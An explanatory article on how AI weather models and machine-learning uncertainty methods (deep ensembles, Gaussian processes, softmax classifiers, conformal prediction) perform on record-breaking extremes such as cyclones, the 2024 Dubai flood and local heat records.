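Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the center, V is the wind speed around it, g is gravity, and f measures the Earth's rotation at a given latitude. For a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the center and 20° latitude, the right-hand side is about 0.0525 m/s², so the pressure surface must rise about 5.4 meters per kilometer outward.

Storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's storms violated it within about 200 km of the center, and the models trained on the full data did no better than those trained without strong cyclones. But the full-data models still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the violation can't explain why the other models failed. Enforcing the balance during training might not have improved their forecasts.

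The experiment covers one network and one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the limitation because they learn in basically the same way, but testing this would require retraining a larger model many times from scratch, which is expensive. They also say that heatwaves or other extremes might be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

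The idea for the ocean-basin test came from a flood in the Dubai area on April 16, 2024, when a storm dropped more rain on parts of the area than usually falls there in a year. The flood reportedly caused five deaths and about $3 billion in insured losses. Averaged over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city, rainfall in ERA5 peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training period.

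*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts from two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and FuXi. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted peak rainfall of 55 mm in nearly the right place and at nearly the right time, though its total for the storm was about 15% too low. Eight days ahead, it predicted about 41 mm, already above the local record. FuXi also got the timing right five days ahead but predicted only about 25 mm.

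A 2026 version of the study covers GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model. According to Messori and colleagues, both forecast the rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though GraphCast's training data contained no local example of so much rain. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast it fairly accurately, so the case doesn't show that AI models outperform physics-based ones.

GraphCast could have forecast the Dubai storm by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai or by learning from equally strong storms in other regions, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. To see whether translocation was possible, they tracked extratropical cyclones between 20°N and 50°N, excluding rain linked to tropical cyclones. The training data contained many storms of the same type as Dubai's that produced at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

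During the Dubai storm, the wind from the south and the humidity were both high for the region but within the recorded range. Together they carried more moisture northward than any earlier storm in the local record. Storms elsewhere in the hemisphere had combined wind and humidity in the same way.

The second piece of evidence is GraphCast's effective receptive field, the set of input locations that influence a given output. The researchers calculated how much the predicted rain near Dubai would change if each input value changed slightly. For a single six-hour step, the forecast depended mostly on nearby conditions, but also on points from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. Some of those points are too far away for any weather signal to reach Dubai in six hours, since air in the fastest jet-stream winds moves about 2,150 km in that time and sound travels about 6,500 km.

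This evidence is indirect. The existence of similar storms shows only that GraphCast could have learned from them. The receptive field shows which current conditions affect a forecast, not which past storms shaped the weights, and the influence of distant conditions may reflect accidental correlations. Translocation also doesn't require a wide receptive field. GraphCast applies the same learned weights at every point of its mesh, so training on a storm over Japan can change the weights used to forecast Dubai's weather, even if that forecast uses no input from Japan.

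A direct test would be to remove the similar storms from the training data and retrain GraphCast, as in the cyclone experiment, but the researchers judged that this would take too much compute. Translocation remains the most plausible explanation, mainly because the cyclone experiment demonstrated it in FourCastNet.

### Why forecasts blur the peak

GraphCast underestimated the wettest recent extratropical storms even though its training data contained wetter ones. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest from 2020 to 2023, which each produced roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. For a storm over Florida in December 2023, it predicted less than 60 mm instead of 90 mm. If it could extrapolate well from weaker storms, it should have had little trouble with storms inside its training range. Its 55 mm forecast for Dubai is near the top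 of the 30 to 60 mm range, so the Dubai success does not imply that it could have forecast a much wetter storm.

Rarity is one possible reason for these low peaks. Another is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Any weather map is equivalent to a sum of waves, from ones thousands of kilometers long to ones that span a few grid cells. Networks reproduce the long waves well but make the short ones too weak. Heavy rain falls in small areas, so weakening the short waves lowers its peaks, even for types of storm that are common in the training data.

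Training on squared error adds to the blurring. Suppose 90 mm of rain falls on one grid cell. A forecast that puts the 90 mm in the neighboring cell is wrong in both cells, which meteorologists call the double penalty, and its squared errors add up to 90² + 90² = 16,200. A forecast of no rain scores 90² = 8,100. If both cells are equally likely to get the rain, predicting 45 mm in each gives the lowest expected total, 45² + 45² = 4,050. Training therefore favors a smooth forecast whenever the exact location is uncertain, and the location becomes more uncertain further ahead.

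FuXi's forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation. One day ahead it predicted 44 mm, well above the local training maximum of 33 mm, but five days ahead it predicted only about 25 mm, even though the storm was equally rare in both cases. FuXi's developers tuned it to keep squared errors low over forecasts of up to 15 days, compared with 3 days for GraphCast, and its maps lose fine detail much faster than GraphCast's as the forecast gets longer.

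In other cases too, AI models predicted where or when an event would happen better than how strong it would be. Messori and colleagues describe the July 2021 rainfall in Henan, China, which broke the national record for a single hour. GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, but it underestimated the amount, which HRES predicted better. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains and lowered temperatures by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the sharp temperature drop. One suggested reason for their better timing is that they had learned the typical speed of such fronts. If so, relying on typical behavior could also cause them to miss whatever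 is unusual about an event.

### Record heat, cold and wind across the globe

Single storms are a weak basis for general conclusions, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every local record in two test years, 2018 and 2020. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any later value beyond these limits as a record.

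In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so one large heatwave can account for thousands. The researchers kept the same thresholds after a new record was set, because the AI models weren't retrained after it.

One study compared HRES with GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Averaged over all cases, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES was better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The results were the same for 2018 and in separate comparisons by season and climate zone.

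The AI models underestimated how many records would be broken and how extreme they would be. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. A cap on the forecasts would produce this pattern. If a model never predicts more than the old record of 40°C, its forecast is at least 1°C too low when the temperature reaches 41°C and at least 3°C too low at 43°C. Zhang and colleagues infer a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. Errors grew much less in HRES, which computes the weather from physical equations that have no special boundary at a past record.

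The AI models also tended to miss the same records, and the researchers suspect this is because the models share training data. Agreement among several such models would therefore give a forecaster little reassurance.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme event happened can reward exaggeration. Suppose one forecaster predicts 42°C every day of the summer, and another makes careful forecasts. If only the days above 40°C count, the first forecaster may well score better, because the false alarms on cooler days are ignored. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

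Zhang and colleagues checked whether HRES only seemed better at forecasting records because it exaggerated extremes. They reported errors on all days, which showed that HRES was not predicting extremes everywhere. They also measured precision, the share of forecast records that came true, and recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. Exaggeration raises recall but lowers precision. When they shifted each model's forecasts up and down to trace this trade-off, HRES had better precision at the same recall. Finally, they compared errors in cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not a record occurred. HRES again had smaller errors.

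These checks don't settle what the straight-line growth in errors means. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that selecting extreme outcomes produces growing errors even for an ideal forecaster. Let Z be the temperature and μ the best possible average forecast from the available information. Over all outcomes, μ is right on average. If one keeps only the outcomes above a threshold u, the average error becomes

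μ − E[Z | Z > u],

where E[Z | Z > u] is the average temperature on the days that pass the threshold. This error is always negative, and it can only stay the same or grow as u rises.

For example, suppose the ideal forecast is 39°C, the actual temperature varies around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, and the record is 40°C. The forecast is on average 1.5°C too low on days that break the record, 2.4°C too low on days that break it by at least 1°C, and 3.3°C too low on days that break it by at least 2°C. The error grows almost linearly with this minimum margin, even though the forecast is ideal and has no upper limit on the temperatures it can predict.

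Selection makes the growth in the AI models' errors poor evidence for a cap, but it does not explain why HRES did better. If HRES's forecasts were random picks from the same bell curve, they would also average 39°C on those days and have the same average error.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that a model trained on squared error predicts the average of all possible outcomes, which is smoother than any single one, whereas HRES computes one physically possible outcome. In more than 80% of cases where temperatures broke heat records in 2022, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 runs from slightly different starting states. A randomly chosen run would be above that average about half of the time, so HRES must have run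 hotter than the ensemble or had an additional advantage in these cases, such as its finer grid.

A forecast that is too low can also be useful if it is consistently too low. Suppose a model never predicts more than 38°C, but temperatures usually break the record on days when it predicts 38°C. A forecaster who knows this can still issue a warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of information. At each location, the study replaced every forecast value with a probability distribution fitted to the outcomes of 2020, requiring that a higher forecast give a higher distribution. It then scored the part of the distribution beyond the record on all days, so that false alarms counted too.

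By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast length. But the fit used outcomes from the same year as the test, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contained, not what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. In a second test by the same group, which used 2022 data and gave all the models the same starting conditions, HRES was best at short range but no longer consistently beat the AI models at longer range.

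### Which dataset counts as the truth

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. This is common practice, but the two datasets often differ on which events are records. In 2020, on a coarser grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 7,754 heat records in ERA5 and 4,102 in the operational analysis, and only 2,548 appeared in both.

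They then scored two-day forecasts of the ERA5 records against each dataset. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight.

| Forecast | Heat records, error against ERA5 (°C) | Heat records, error against operational analysis (°C) | Wind records, error against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind records, error against operational analysis (m/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
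| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For both heat and cold records, each kind of model is more accurate when judged against the dataset closest to its own training or starting conditions, so which kind forecasts temperature better depends largely on the choice of dataset. For wind, HRES has the smallest error against both datasets, so that part of Zhang and colleagues' result is more robust.

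Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring all three against the operational analysis, and HRES still did better. GraphCast's developers had even fine-tuned the operational version on that analysis for 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. This should have helped GraphCast, so its worse performance is fairly strong evidence against that model, but weaker evidence against models that forecast a range of outcomes.

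### Models that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce an ensemble of possible forecasts instead of one average. Developers train them to match the whole distribution of outcomes, so a single run doesn't need to be smooth. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this expectation on the weather of 2022, and the results mostly favor the AI models.

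Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of record heat from two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved this score by 24% and GenCast by 21%. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

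A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, so much of the gap in missed records came from systematic errors that forecasters can correct without AI. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the AI models.

These results used the operational analysis as the truth. Against ERA5, the two AI models lost most of their advantage and did worse than the physics-based ensemble at some times of day. The researchers therefore also checked the forecasts against temperatures from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better than the physics-based ensemble, with Brier scores for records 7% to 10% better three days ahead and 16% to 19% better twelve hours later, when most of the world's land is in daylight. Even so, about half of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, while 62% to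 63% were above every member of the physics-based one.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using ERA5 as the main reference. They scored the errors in the forecast probabilities of values beyond the record, counting all days. Two days ahead, the four models improved on the physics-based ensemble by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. For wind, three were 16% to 19% better, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead, and for heat it was 2% to 10% at ten days.

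The researchers also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps scaled to the normal year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI models' advantage for heat grew to between 55% and 62%. A hard cap at the record would make such a result unlikely, but only 28 combinations of place and time in 2022 were that hot. The physics-based ensemble also gave such heat about eight times too much probability, so the AI models gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the extreme heat that did occur, three of the four AI models had larger errors than the physics-based ensemble.

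The results for cold are better evidence of skill on the events themselves. In the 203 cases where temperatures fell two standard deviations below the record low, all four AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. Strong wind was harder to forecast. Only one of the four models still beat the ensemble ten days ahead for winds two standard deviations above the record.

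Both studies cover a single year, and they disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues compared it with the operational analysis and found that heat records happened 1.48 times as often as it predicted. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared it with ERA5 and found that it predicted the most extreme heat records far too often. The two studies also used different thresholds. An ensemble whose usual temperatures differ from ERA5's can be wrong about ERA5 records even when it forecasts the weather correctly. The station results avoid part of this problem, so they are the best evidence that AI ensembles now predict record heat better than the physics-based ensemble.

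### Local records and global ones

The success of AI ensembles on heat is consistent with FourCastNet's failure on cyclones, because "unprecedented" means different things in the two tests. Most of the heat tests define a record by place and month. A hot day in March can break the local record for March and still be cooler than an ordinary day in July. Many other places will also have had similar weather, so a global model may have plenty of relevant examples. The Dubai storm was unprecedented for its region at any time of year, but not for the hemisphere. The strongest cyclones in the FourCastNet experiment had no close equivalent anywhere in the training data.

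Biegert and colleagues also used each place's all-time heat record instead of its monthly records, and the AI models still contained more information than HRES. But a temperature that sets an all-time record in one place can be common somewhere else.

AI models have had mixed results forecasting heatwaves that break records by a wide margin. Messori and colleagues report that during the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual locations, but less accurate over the whole region and period. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) tested how quickly errors grow in extreme heat and cold. AIFS's errors barely grew during the same heatwave, but the models did much worse in the Texas freeze of February 2021. The differences between models were more closely linked to their training methods than to their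 network designs. The paper covers only four events, so this is weak evidence that better training can reduce the problem for heat.

AI models still forecast the intensity of tropical cyclones less well than their tracks. Messori and colleagues report that three AI models forecast the path of Hurricane Helene in 2024 as well as the main US physics-based model did. Unlike the US model, they underestimated the storm's low-level winds and the drop in its central pressure. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI ensembles can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, because there are too few such events for the statistics they used on heat. They suggest testing how much the newer models depend on similar past events by removing the extremes from the training data and retraining the models, as the FourCastNet study did.

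## Why the stated uncertainty can be too wide or too narrow

Many models give a margin of error with each prediction. For events outside the range of the training data, that margin depends on assumptions, just as the prediction does. A margin that is too narrow makes a bad forecast look reliable, and one that is too wide doesn't help people decide what to do.

### Splitting the variance of a forecast

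Deep ensembles are a common way to get a margin of error from neural networks. The modeler trains several networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training cases. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the alternatives and rates deep ensembles as the gold standard.

Each network i predicts a mean outcome μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the squared deviation from that mean to expect on average. The variance of the combined forecast then has two parts:

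total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The average of the ensemble members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even with a perfect model. The variance of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty, the lack of knowledge that more data could reduce.

Suppose five networks learn from a river record without any very large floods, and then forecast the runoff from an unprecedented storm. These are invented numbers:

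| Network | Predicted mean (mm) | Predicted variance (mm²) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 58 | 25 |
| 2 | 59 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 | 25 |
| 4 | 61 | 25 |
| 5 | 62 | 25 |

The average variance is 25. The means average 60 mm, and their variance, which is the epistemic part, is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The total variance is 27, so the standard deviation is 5.2 mm and the 95% interval is about 50 to 70 mm. If the river then produces 110 mm, the forecast is wrong by almost ten standard deviations, even though the epistemic part was only 7% of the stated variance.

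The networks agree because they learned from the same record, and starting them from different weights doesn't add the floods it is missing. Real ensembles can fail this way too. When models were trained without strong cyclones, all 255 of their forecasts for Hurricane Lee made the storm far too weak.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the model can observe. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modeling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric under one choice of inputs and epistemic under another. If a flood model has no data on soil wetness, two identical storms can produce very different floods, and the difference looks like chance. Adding a soil sensor makes part of that difference predictable.

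### What agreement between networks leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. For squared error, their argument starts from a sum of four terms:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance from the data + variance from training.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all the records and training runs the modeler might have had. The variance from the data is how much predictions would change with another record of the same length. The variance from training comes from random starting weights and other random choices in training. Disagreement within a deep ensemble measures only this last term. In the flood example, the average forecast had a squared error of 2,500, while the stated variance was 27.

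One test used an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. An ensemble of ten networks failed to follow the oscillations, but its members agreed with each other, so the epistemic estimate stayed low where the predictions were wrong. The error appeared in the aleatoric estimate instead. For example, if the noise has a variance of 1 and the predicted mean is off by 3, the variance that best fits the data is 1 + 3² = 10. Someone relying on these two estimates would conclude that more data could not help, although the networks needed more data.

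A network can learn to raise its aleatoric estimate to account for a poor fit only where training data reveal the errors. Training doesn't penalize it for predicting too small a variance for a storm more extreme than any in the record, so its aleatoric and epistemic estimates can both be too low.

Jiménez and colleagues measured the variance that the deep ensemble missed by drawing 20 new datasets from the same artificial process and training ten networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than the deep ensemble's estimate, which covered only the variance from randomness in training. Ensembles trained on resampled versions of a single dataset also underestimated the variance. Resampling is especially weak for catastrophes, because it cannot add a flood to a record that has none.

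Jain and Bates (2025) are more favorable to ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They separated the variation due to random seeds from the variation due to resampling the data, and found that seeds accounted for most of it in their classification tasks. An ensemble that measures only the variation due to seeds would therefore miss little of the variance. But their theory assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true process exactly, which rules out the kind of bias that makes five networks agree on 60 mm. The two papers disagree about how much variance ensembles miss, but the flood example is mainly a problem of bias.

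A later reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), proves that if a model's epistemic uncertainty is calibrated, its spread cannot also encode its bias. It still argues for trusting such a calibrated model locally. For an unprecedented event, however, there are no past outcomes to check the calibration against.

### Wide intervals from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows away from the data. The modeler starts with a prior, which includes a mean m, a standard deviation s and a rule for how strongly the outcomes of two inputs are correlated. A common rule makes the correlation fall with the distance d between the inputs:

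r = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)).

The length ℓ sets how far the influence of a data point reaches. With one exact observation y, the prediction at distance d is

mean = m + r · (y − m) and variance = s² · (1 − r²).

Close to the observation, r is near 1, so the mean is near y and the variance is near zero. Far from it, r is near zero, so the mean and variance are near their prior values. With many observations the formula uses matrices, but both still return to their prior values far from all the observations.

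Suppose the only recorded storm dropped 100 mm of rain and produced 60 mm of runoff. The modeler chose a prior mean of 20 mm of runoff, a prior standard deviation of 30 mm and a length scale of 50 mm of rain.

| Rain (mm) | Predicted mean runoff (mm) | 95% interval (mm) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 60 | 60 to 60 |
| 150 | 44 | −2 to 91 |
| 200 | 25 | −33 to 84 |
| 300 | 20 | −39 to 79 |

The model predicts less runoff from a larger storm, and its intervals include negative runoff, which is impossible. At 300 mm of rain, the observation has almost no effect, and the interval is the prior mean plus or minus 1.96 prior standard deviations. Modelers often fit s and ℓ to the data, but the width then reflects the variation among recorded storms, which are mostly ordinary. A different correlation rule, such as one that includes a linear trend, would not return to this interval.

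A wide interval is appropriate if the prior expresses real knowledge and the data add nothing to it. For instance, the modeler might know roughly how much runoff the catchment could produce, but not where in that range the runoff from this storm will fall.

The interval may still be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose a levee holds back up to 70 mm of runoff. With a prior standard deviation of 30 mm, the model gives a 4.8% chance that the 300 mm storm will overtop it. With 15 mm the chance is 0.04%, and with 100 mm it is 31%. The town's decision about whether to raise the levee would therefore depend on a number that the modeler picked. The same interval could support a cheaper decision, such as using a physics-based model instead of the learned one for this storm.

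Distance from the training data is also an imperfect measure of how uncertain a prediction should be. If a known law connects a distant case to the recorded ones, the answer for that case may be certain. Rocha and colleagues tested this with a wave pattern around a central point. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Distance-based methods rated those queries the most uncertain, while deep ensembles gave confident wrong answers to them.

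### Classifiers that grow more confident far from the data

Classifiers usually turn a score for each class into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

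Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the probability a ReLU network assigns to its predicted class approaches 100% as the input moves away from zero in almost any direction. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear within each. A straight path that leaves a convex region can't return to it, so a straight path outward from zero eventually stays in one region. There, each class score changes at a constant rate along the path, so the gap between the score with the highest rate and the others grows without limit.

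The proof requires that no two classes have identical rates in the final region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect. When Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors, networks trained on four image datasets reached 99.9% confidence at median factors between 1.5 and 28.

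Real unfamiliar images usually produce lower confidence than familiar ones, which seems to contradict the theorem. The table gives the average confidence of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object and animal. The last column shows the results when the network was also trained to give all ten kinds equal probability on noise images, including ones altered to raise its confidence.

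| Test images | Standard training (%) | Training with noise images (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar kinds of object | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| Objects from another 100-class dataset | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Random noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |

The two results are compatible because pixel brightness has a fixed maximum, so a valid image can't move outward without limit. Within those limits, unfamiliar images often produce weaker internal signals, and predictions drift towards a constant. Confidence is then lower than usual but can still be much too high. If an image gives no reason to favour any of ten classes, a network should give each one 10%, but the standard network's confidence averaged 80% on house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

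Rainfall and wind speed have no fixed maximum in a model's input, so flood and storm classifiers are closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than image classifiers are. But the theorem does not give the distance at which confidence becomes extreme, and a storm twice the size of any on record may not be far enough. The extra training with noise may not help much with extreme storms, because they resemble ordinary ones in many ways, and the training lowered confidence on house numbers but not on photographs that resembled the training set.

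*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) instead attributes the overconfidence mainly to standard training, which settles on one set of weights and ignores the uncertainty about them. To illustrate, suppose an ensemble has five networks and, far from the data, four are almost certain of a flood while the fifth is almost certain of no flood. Their average probability of a flood is about 80%, however far out the input lies. But if all five wrongly predict a flood with near certainty, the average approaches 100% again.

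Some designs avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that in a radial basis function network, which builds its scores from bumps centered on the training cases, the predicted probabilities of the classes become equal far from the data. With two classes, flood and no flood, that means 50% each. As with the Gaussian process, the model's design fixes this number regardless of the river's actual flood risk.

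### A comparison on withheld regions

In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on a problem with known answers. A turbulence closure is a formula that supplies the effect of small eddies in a simulation of a moving fluid. The one they used has two inputs, three outputs and two regions with different equations. They trained each method only on one region, then only on the other.

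They tested a deep ensemble of 40 networks, an exact Gaussian process, an approximate Gaussian process that needs less computation, and two methods that draw many predictions from one trained network. The first of these two, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random units for each prediction. The second, stochastic variational inference, learns a probability distribution over the weights and draws new weights from it for each prediction.

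The table gives the typical error (root mean square) and the miscalibration area, which measures the mismatch between stated and observed frequencies. A miscalibration area of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is the worst possible.

| Method | Error, trained on region A | Miscalibration, trained on region A | Error, trained on region B | Miscalibration, trained on region B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.363 | 0.028 | 0.289 |
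| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.021 | 0.285 | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.485 | 0.059 | 0.439 |

No method extrapolated well. The deep ensemble's error was 80 to 90 times as large as when it had trained on both regions, and the exact Gaussian process's error was more than 800 times as large. The Gaussian process was still the most accurate method, but its stated uncertainty was less well calibrated than the ensemble's. Grogan and colleagues think the Gaussian process's uncertainty was probably too wide where the error was low.

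When trained on region A, the ensemble and the variational method were overconfident in the withheld region. When trained on region B, every method except the ensemble gave uncertainty that simply grew with distance from the data, although the largest errors were not at the farthest points. The ensemble's spread matched the errors better but was too narrow at the border of the training data. This border matters for catastrophes because the next record flood may be only a little larger than the last one.

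Grogan and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles were the best method, mainly because they gave the true values the highest probability on average. Dropout did very badly, but the reported dropout rate was only 0.1%. At that rate, more than nine in ten predictions from networks this small would drop no units, so the result is weak evidence about dropout at normal rates. The comparison also uses only one smooth formula with two inputs, and the ranking could differ for a weather model with millions of inputs.

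### Agents that need to know when to ask for help

Uncertainty estimates matter most when someone acts on them. In an early study of this, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents by trial and reward in a limited number of simple game worlds and then tested them in new ones. In the simplest game, the agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid without stepping on a square of lava. Even agents that performed perfectly on 1,000 training grids still walked into the lava in new ones.

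Averaging nine networks reduced these catastrophes, as did a separate classifier that blocked actions it classified as dangerous. In CoinRun, a harder game with jumps over lava, averaging five agents made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because an agent that jumps badly lands in the lava several steps later and cannot avoid it once in mid-air.

Disagreement between the five agents was still a useful warning. Each agent estimated how much reward lay ahead, and the researchers combined the mean and standard deviation of these estimates into an alarm that could call a human. After the agents had trained on ten levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, which would leave more time to intervene, and less when the agents had trained on more levels. The agents had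 met lava many times in training, so the experiment tested a familiar danger in new surroundings, and an unfamiliar danger should be harder to predict.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that consults a mentor whenever its situation is unlike anything it has experienced. Under standard assumptions of learning theory, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time, even if some errors are irreparable. The result depends on a measure of distance between situations and assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. If a safe situation and a disastrous one are very close by this measure, the agent may not ask for help.

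### Intervals set from past errors

Conformal prediction takes the width of an interval from the errors a model has already made. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, explain the common "split" version and its limits for rare events. The modeler trains a model on one part of the data and sets aside n other cases for calibration. For flood warnings, the relevant error is how far the observed flow exceeded the prediction. The modeler sorts the n errors from smallest to largest, takes the one with rank

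k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and adds it to each new prediction as a safety margin. Here α is the tolerated chance of a miss. With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error.

This works if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so it is at most the k-th smallest calibration error with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even for an inaccurate model, though the margin will be wide.

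But the guarantee covers the average over all cases. Suppose a 99% interval contains the observed flow on 9,950 of 10,000 days, and the 50 misses are all 50 of the flood days, when the interval is needed most. Its coverage is still 99.5%, better than guaranteed. Pasche and colleagues note that no method can generally guarantee coverage for each specific set of conditions without further assumptions.

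Very high confidence also requires a lot of calibration data. For a 99.9% interval (α = 0.001), 999 cases give a rank of 1,000 · 0.999 = 999, so the margin is the largest error. With 998 cases, the formula still gives rank 999, but there are only 998 errors, so the method returns an infinite interval, which meets the guarantee but is useless.

Even with 999 calibration cases, the margin is unreliable because it depends on a single error. The guaranteed 99.9% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. Any particular set has a 5% chance of giving true coverage below 99.7%, with more than three times as many misses as intended. Daily data supply cases quickly, but a 99.9% daily interval still fails about once every 2.7 years. An interval that fails only once in 200 years would need about 73,000 calibration days, or 200 years of data.

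Pasche and colleagues tested the method on the Aare river in Bern, with ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At moderately extreme confidence levels, the standard method gave worse coverage than the unadjusted predictions. At the two highest levels, including 99.99%, it gave infinite intervals. The researchers obtained finite intervals by fitting a statistical model to the largest errors, which relies on the assumptions of extreme value theory. They also left out all data after 1999, because the river's behavior had changed and the earlier errors no longer represented it.

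### Testing uncertainty without catastrophes

To check calibration directly, researchers collect many forecasts with the same stated probability and count how often the event happened. This is impossible when the record contains one or two catastrophes, so they test uncertainty estimates on substitute tasks. The most common task is checking whether a model is more uncertain about out-of-distribution inputs than about familiar ones.

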